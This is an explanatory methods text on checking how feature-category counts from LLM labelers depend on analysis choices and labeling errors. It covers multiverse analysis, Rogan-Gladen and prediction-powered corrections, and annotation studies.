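Psychologists already have a method for this. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) recommended listing the reasonable options for every step of data processing and running the same analysis on every combination. They applied it to two published surveys about whether women's religious and political views vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle. Five arbitrary choices, such as which days count as fertile, gave 120 combinations for the first survey and 210 for the second. For religiosity, the published analysis of the first survey had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result, compared with 88 of 210 in the second survey.

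For the comparison of models A and B, a crossed re-analysis could go as follows:

1. Express the conclusion as a number, such as the percentage change in "Safety" features, and set the limits for survival.
2. List the reasonable options for each choice. These might be three labelers from different companies, two prompts, three taxonomies, three random samples of activating examples and three dictionary seeds.
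3. Drop combinations that contradict themselves, such as a prompt that allows several categories per feature with a taxonomy that allows only one.
4. Recompute the number for every remaining combination, or cell.
5. Report all the results, arranged so that readers can see which choices change them.

These options give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 cells. If each dictionary yields 200 features to label, the labelers write 5,400 explanations and assign 32,400 categories. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, the explanations would cost about a dollar. Most of the expense is training three crosscoders. Each seed produces different features, so researchers compare category totals between seeds, not individual features.

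The next table shows hypothetical counts of "Safety" features in nine of the cells, with model A first and model B second.

| Labeler | Anything about harm | Harm, without product warnings | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 → 18 (+50%) | 12 → 12 (0%) | 7 → 7 (0%) |
| Second | 14 → 19 (+36%) | 13 → 12 (−8%) | 9 → 8 (−11%) |
| Third | 10 → 16 (+60%) | 9 → 10 (+11%) | 6 → 7 (+17%) |

With the broad definition, all three labelers find an increase. With the two narrow definitions, the labelers disagree on even the direction of the change. So the researchers can say that model B has more features about harm in the broad sense, but not that it has more features for refusing requests. Reporting only the average change over the nine cells, about 17%, would hide this disagreement.

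Testing every combination of labeler and taxonomy can also reveal results that changing one at a time would miss. Starting from the top left cell, a researcher who changed only the labeler or only the taxonomy would not see a decrease. The stability check in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* changes one factor at a time and tests explanation scores instead of categories.

A crossed re-analysis has no natural threshold for calling a result robust. Steegen et al. don't propose one, and they describe their own re-analysis as subjective because someone has to decide which options are reasonable. Researchers could make a result look robust by adding 20 nearly identical prompts. The cells also share features, and the labelers may share biases, so agreement across 162 cells is much weaker evidence than agreement across 162 independent studies would be.

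The method is most useful for finding the choice that most affects the results. In the fertility surveys, the results depended heavily on how researchers classified women who chose "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen et al. suggest rewording that answer in future surveys. For the table above, the equivalent step is to decide whether product warnings belong in the category, given the claim the researchers want to make.

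### How labeling errors change a count

A labeler's errors can create a difference between two models that have the same features. Two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of true "Safety" features that the labeler puts in the category, and specificity is the share of other features that it leaves out. If the true share of "Safety" features is θ, the observed share is

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

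Suppose models A and B each have a dictionary of 10,000 features, of which 500 (5%) truly concern safety. The labeler's sensitivity is 0.85 for both models, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.94 for B, perhaps because B has more features for household warnings, which are easy to mistake for safety features.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True "Safety" features found | 425 | 425 |
| Other features labeled "Safety" | 285 | 570 |
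| Observed share | 7.1% | 9.95% |
| Share of the labeled features that are wrong | 40% | 57% |

The "Safety" category appears to grow by 40%, although nothing has changed. A specificity of 0.97 produces 285 false positives among the 9,500 features outside the category, which is more than half the number of true "Safety" features.

If model A's error rates applied to both models, a true rise from 5% to 7.5% would look like a 29% increase instead of a 50% increase.

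Small categories tend to look too large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the observed share is too high whenever the true share is below

$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity})+(1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

and too low whenever it is above. For model A's labeler, this threshold is 0.03/0.18, or about 17%. In a taxonomy with 30 categories, most will be smaller than that.

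A crossed re-analysis would reveal these errors only if the labelers made different ones. If all of them mistake household warnings for safety features, every cell will show the same false increase. To detect a shared error, people need to check some of the labels.

### Correcting a count with human labels

If researchers know the labeler's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true share. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

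$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

It gives (0.071 − 0.03)/0.82 = 5% for model A and (0.0995 − 0.06)/0.79 = 5% for model B, so the false increase disappears.

This correction works only with each model's own error rates. Applying model A's rates to model B gives (0.0995 − 0.03)/0.82 = 8.5%, which raises the false increase from 40% to 70%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Language models judged whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

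| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was poor, especially on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where guessing gives 1. Fiedler recommends reporting this sum minus 1, called Youden's J, for each model, along with the difference between the two. For a rare category, though, a small difference isn't very reassuring, and the specificities are more informative. In the example of models A and B, J is 0.82 and 0.79, yet the gap is enough to create the false increase.

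Measuring specificity precisely takes many human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of how often comments by different reviewers matched, used a classifier with rates close to model A's and reported a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 0.968. With only 94 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. The correction also can't recover what a labeler never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checking another AI system's conversations flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was still zero.

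**Prediction-powered inference** doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the idea of using a small set of trusted labels to measure how far the model's labels shift the result, then removing that shift. For a share, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat y_j - y_j\right)$$

where people label m randomly chosen features, y is 1 if a person assigns the feature to the category and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the model's label in the same form. Suppose people check 200 of model A's 10,000 features and put 10 in "Safety", while the labeler put 14 of the same 200 there. The labeler's share is 2 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 7.1% − 2% = 5.1%.

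If the model's labels are poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight λ that depends on how good the labels are:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p - \bar{\hat y})$$

Here ȳ is the share of the checked sample that people put in the category, and the last term is the model's share in that sample. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods and proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Its formulas give the following margins for model A with 200 human labels.

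| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (about 0.58) | ±2.2 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the model's labels. Its one advantage, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that it still works when the proportion of "Safety" features differs between the checked features and the dictionary, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

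*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that model labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a share equal to R², the squared correlation between the two. For model A, R² is 0.48, so model labels would reduce the number by almost half. People would still need to label about 750 features from each model, instead of about 1,500, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%.

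**Design-based supervised learning**, by Egami and colleagues, allows people to check some features more often than others. As Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, describe it, the method stays valid however biased the model's labels are, provided that every feature has a known chance of a human check and that the chance is never zero. In its simplest form, it replaces each label with

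$$\tilde y_i = \hat y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)$$

where π is the feature's chance of being checked, and R is 1 if someone checked it and 0 if not. Unchecked features keep the model's label. If a feature had a 1 in 50 chance and the person disagrees with the model, the correction counts 50 times, because the feature stands in for about 50 others. Researchers then use the new values in their analysis, such as a regression that compares the two models.

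Checking a larger share of the features that the labeler put in a category helps when the category is rare. Suppose people check a fifth of the 710 features that the labeler put in "Safety" for model A and a fiftieth of the rest, about 330 features in total. The margin of error is then about ±1.4 points, compared with about ±2.0 if they check the same number chosen completely at random.

All these corrections move the count toward what the human labelers would have produced. Experts often disagree about features, so a second expert could produce a different corrected count, which is a reason to include several people in the crossed re-analysis. The corrections also make the most sense for whole dictionaries. The two lists in the SimPO comparison together had only about 200 features, which one person could label in under four hours at one per minute.

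### What happens in text annotation

The largest test of how labelers affect conclusions comes from social science. Baumann and colleagues took 37 labeling tasks from published datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from human labels with the conclusion from each set of model labels and counted how often the two differed.

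| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first error rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the next two apply to hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates.

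Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o did, because random errors affect both groups of texts equally. A language model can make more errors on one group than on the other, which is how the false increase for model B arose.

Accurate labels didn't always prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was still 50% with labels that had an F1 score of 0.93. Errors were most common when a p-value was close to 0.05, where a few changed labels can alter whether a result is significant. A dishonest researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and reversed 68% of the real ones, by choosing among the tested models and prompts. Since almost any hypothesis has some combination of model and prompt that gives the wrong answer, requiring every cell of a crossed re-analysis to agree would be too strict.

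Using only 100 human labels reduced false differences to around 10%, but combining human labels with the model's without a correction left them at 30% to 38%. Correcting the combined labels with design-based supervised learning or a related method reduced false differences, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones than using the combined labels uncorrected. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

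A feature labeler's errors can also be related to the groups being compared, even when its accuracy is high. But these percentages don't apply directly to features. The best-performing model in the study was GPT-4o, and current models are much more capable. The researchers also removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, and doing the same for features would discard a large share of them. Feature labelers usually work from another model's explanation, which adds another source of error. Some of the conclusions in the study differed only because one result was just above p = 0.05 and the other just below.

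Two other studies show how differently language models can label the same material. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), small models judged whether a medical chatbot had advised patients to see a doctor. According to OLMo's labels, the chatbot gave this advice more often when patients wrote with little detail than when they wrote carefully, but Qwen's labels of the same answers showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

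In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for synchronized behavior such as group singing in descriptions of rituals. The models agreed with one another much less than two human coders did (an average kappa of 0.23 compared with 0.57). Even the best models reported behavior that wasn't there more often than the humans did. The humans made this error only 4% of the time and were more likely to miss behavior that was present. False positives usually distort the count of a rare category more than misses do.

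### What happens with features

No published study appears to have varied both the labeler and the taxonomy on the same learned features. Some have varied one part of the process. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders with different random seeds on one classifier and found that some classes were consistently easier than others to disrupt by suppressing features. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026) labeled features of network traffic as high, low or neutral in five categories and tried 35 pairs of cutoffs. At least 83% of the labels stayed the same, and none switched between high and low.

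Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative case. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, they changed the dictionary and, separately, the method of identifying safety features. They wanted a small set of training examples that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They chose prompts that together activate as many safety features as possible, so the result depends on which features count as safety features.

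In their main method, a feature of Llama 3.1 8B counts as a safety feature if it fires on a larger share of prompts from a safety dataset than from a general one. This gave 54,390 of the 131,072 features when the safety dataset was TRIDENT-Edge, and 30,861 when it was OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. As an alternative, they had the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the features' explanations and answer whether each was "safety-related", a term they did not define. It picked 11,470 features, of which 8,718 fire on TRIDENT-Edge.

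The two methods share 7,509 features on TRIDENT-Edge, or 86% of DeepSeek's list. Most of that overlap would be expected by chance. The activation method counts 70% of the 77,291 features that TRIDENT-Edge activates as safety features, so a random list would also overlap by about 70%. Cohen's kappa for the two methods is only about 0.05.

Neither list is clearly right. The activation method is meant to cover as many risks as possible, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it includes irrelevant features. They checked its 50 highest-scoring features manually and found that 10 had nothing to do with safety, including one for pedicures and beauty treatments. DeepSeek's list depends on explanations that may be wrong. Depending on which list it used, a paper could have reported that 41% or 9% of the dictionary concerns safety.

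The next table shows how these changes affected the training result. The score is an F1 that combines the share of harmful requests a model doesn't comply with and the share of harmless ones it answers. The last row is for WildJailbreak, an existing dataset about 100 times larger.

| Training examples | Safety features (TRIDENT-Edge) | Llama 3.1 score | Qwen3.5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, activation method | 54,390 | 82.3 | 87.1 |
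| 2,400, DeepSeek's labels | 8,718 | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| 2,400, activation method, retrained dictionary | 58,729 | 79.4 | 88.0 |
| 262,000, WildJailbreak | not used | 79.4 | 79.7 |

For the third row, the researchers trained the dictionary further on a mixture of safety text and general text. The number of safety features rose by only 8%, but just 914 of the 2,400 selected examples stayed the same.

The paper concludes that the small dataset works better than the much larger one. For Qwen, this holds with both DeepSeek's labels and the retrained dictionary, with a lead of 6 to 8 points. For Llama, the small dataset is 3 points ahead with the original method, 5 points behind with DeepSeek's labels, and level with the retrained dictionary. Most of the loss with DeepSeek's labels came from harmless requests, of which Llama answered 61% instead of 72%. Some of these differences may not come from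 the features, because half of each dataset consists of prompts that language models rewrote, and the researchers repeated the rewriting with the retrained dictionary.

Unlike a plain recount, the test shows whether the choice of features matters for something the researchers care about. Two lists with little in common led to similar results for Qwen, so disagreement about labels doesn't always overturn a conclusion.

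### Permutation tests, blinding and fixed taxonomies

A crossed re-analysis shows how much a result depends on the researchers' choices, but each cell may contain too few features to rule out chance. A **permutation test** estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It uses the same idea as Fisher's exact test, but the researchers actually reassign the 200 labeled features to models A and B at random, thousands of times, and recount "Safety" each time. If the real counts are 12 and 18, about 32% of the shuffles will produce a difference at least that large, so the result could easily be chance.

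The same shuffles can test all the cells together. For each dictionary, the researchers shuffle the features between the models once, recompute every cell that uses that dictionary, and record the median change over all the cells. They then compare the real median with the shuffled medians. This accounts for the overlap between cells, because each shuffle affects them all. To test whichever category changed most, they record the largest change in each shuffle instead of the median.

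Permutation tests take little effort because they require no new labeling. They assume that features are interchangeable, so if one concept has split into five similar features, the researchers should move all five together. They also can't detect biased labels. In the example with 10,000 features per model, the false increase from 7.1% to 9.95% would be highly significant.

**Blind labeling** keeps the labeler from treating features differently based on which of the two models they came from. The researchers shuffle the features and remove the models' names. This takes very little effort, but some features will still reveal their model, such as those that fire on the markers used only in a chat model's conversations. Blinding wouldn't have prevented the false increase for model B, because those errors came from the kind of text its features fire on. Blinding works best when people or models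 also write the explanations blind, since an explanation may contain hints about the model.

**Fixing the taxonomy in advance** stops researchers from drawing category boundaries around differences they have already seen. That was a risk in the SimPO comparison, where regrouping the categories changed several headline results. But a fixed list may have no category for an unexpected feature. As a compromise, researchers can pool both models' features, build the taxonomy from a random half, and count only the other half. Counting half as many features makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

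A fixed taxonomy is still only one of several reasonable ones. Steegen et al. make this point about preregistration, the practice of publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the most convenient result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable plan would have given a different one. Baumann and colleagues suggest preregistering several combinations of models and prompts and reporting all the results, which would do both. For feature counts, the plan would also list the taxonomies to be used.
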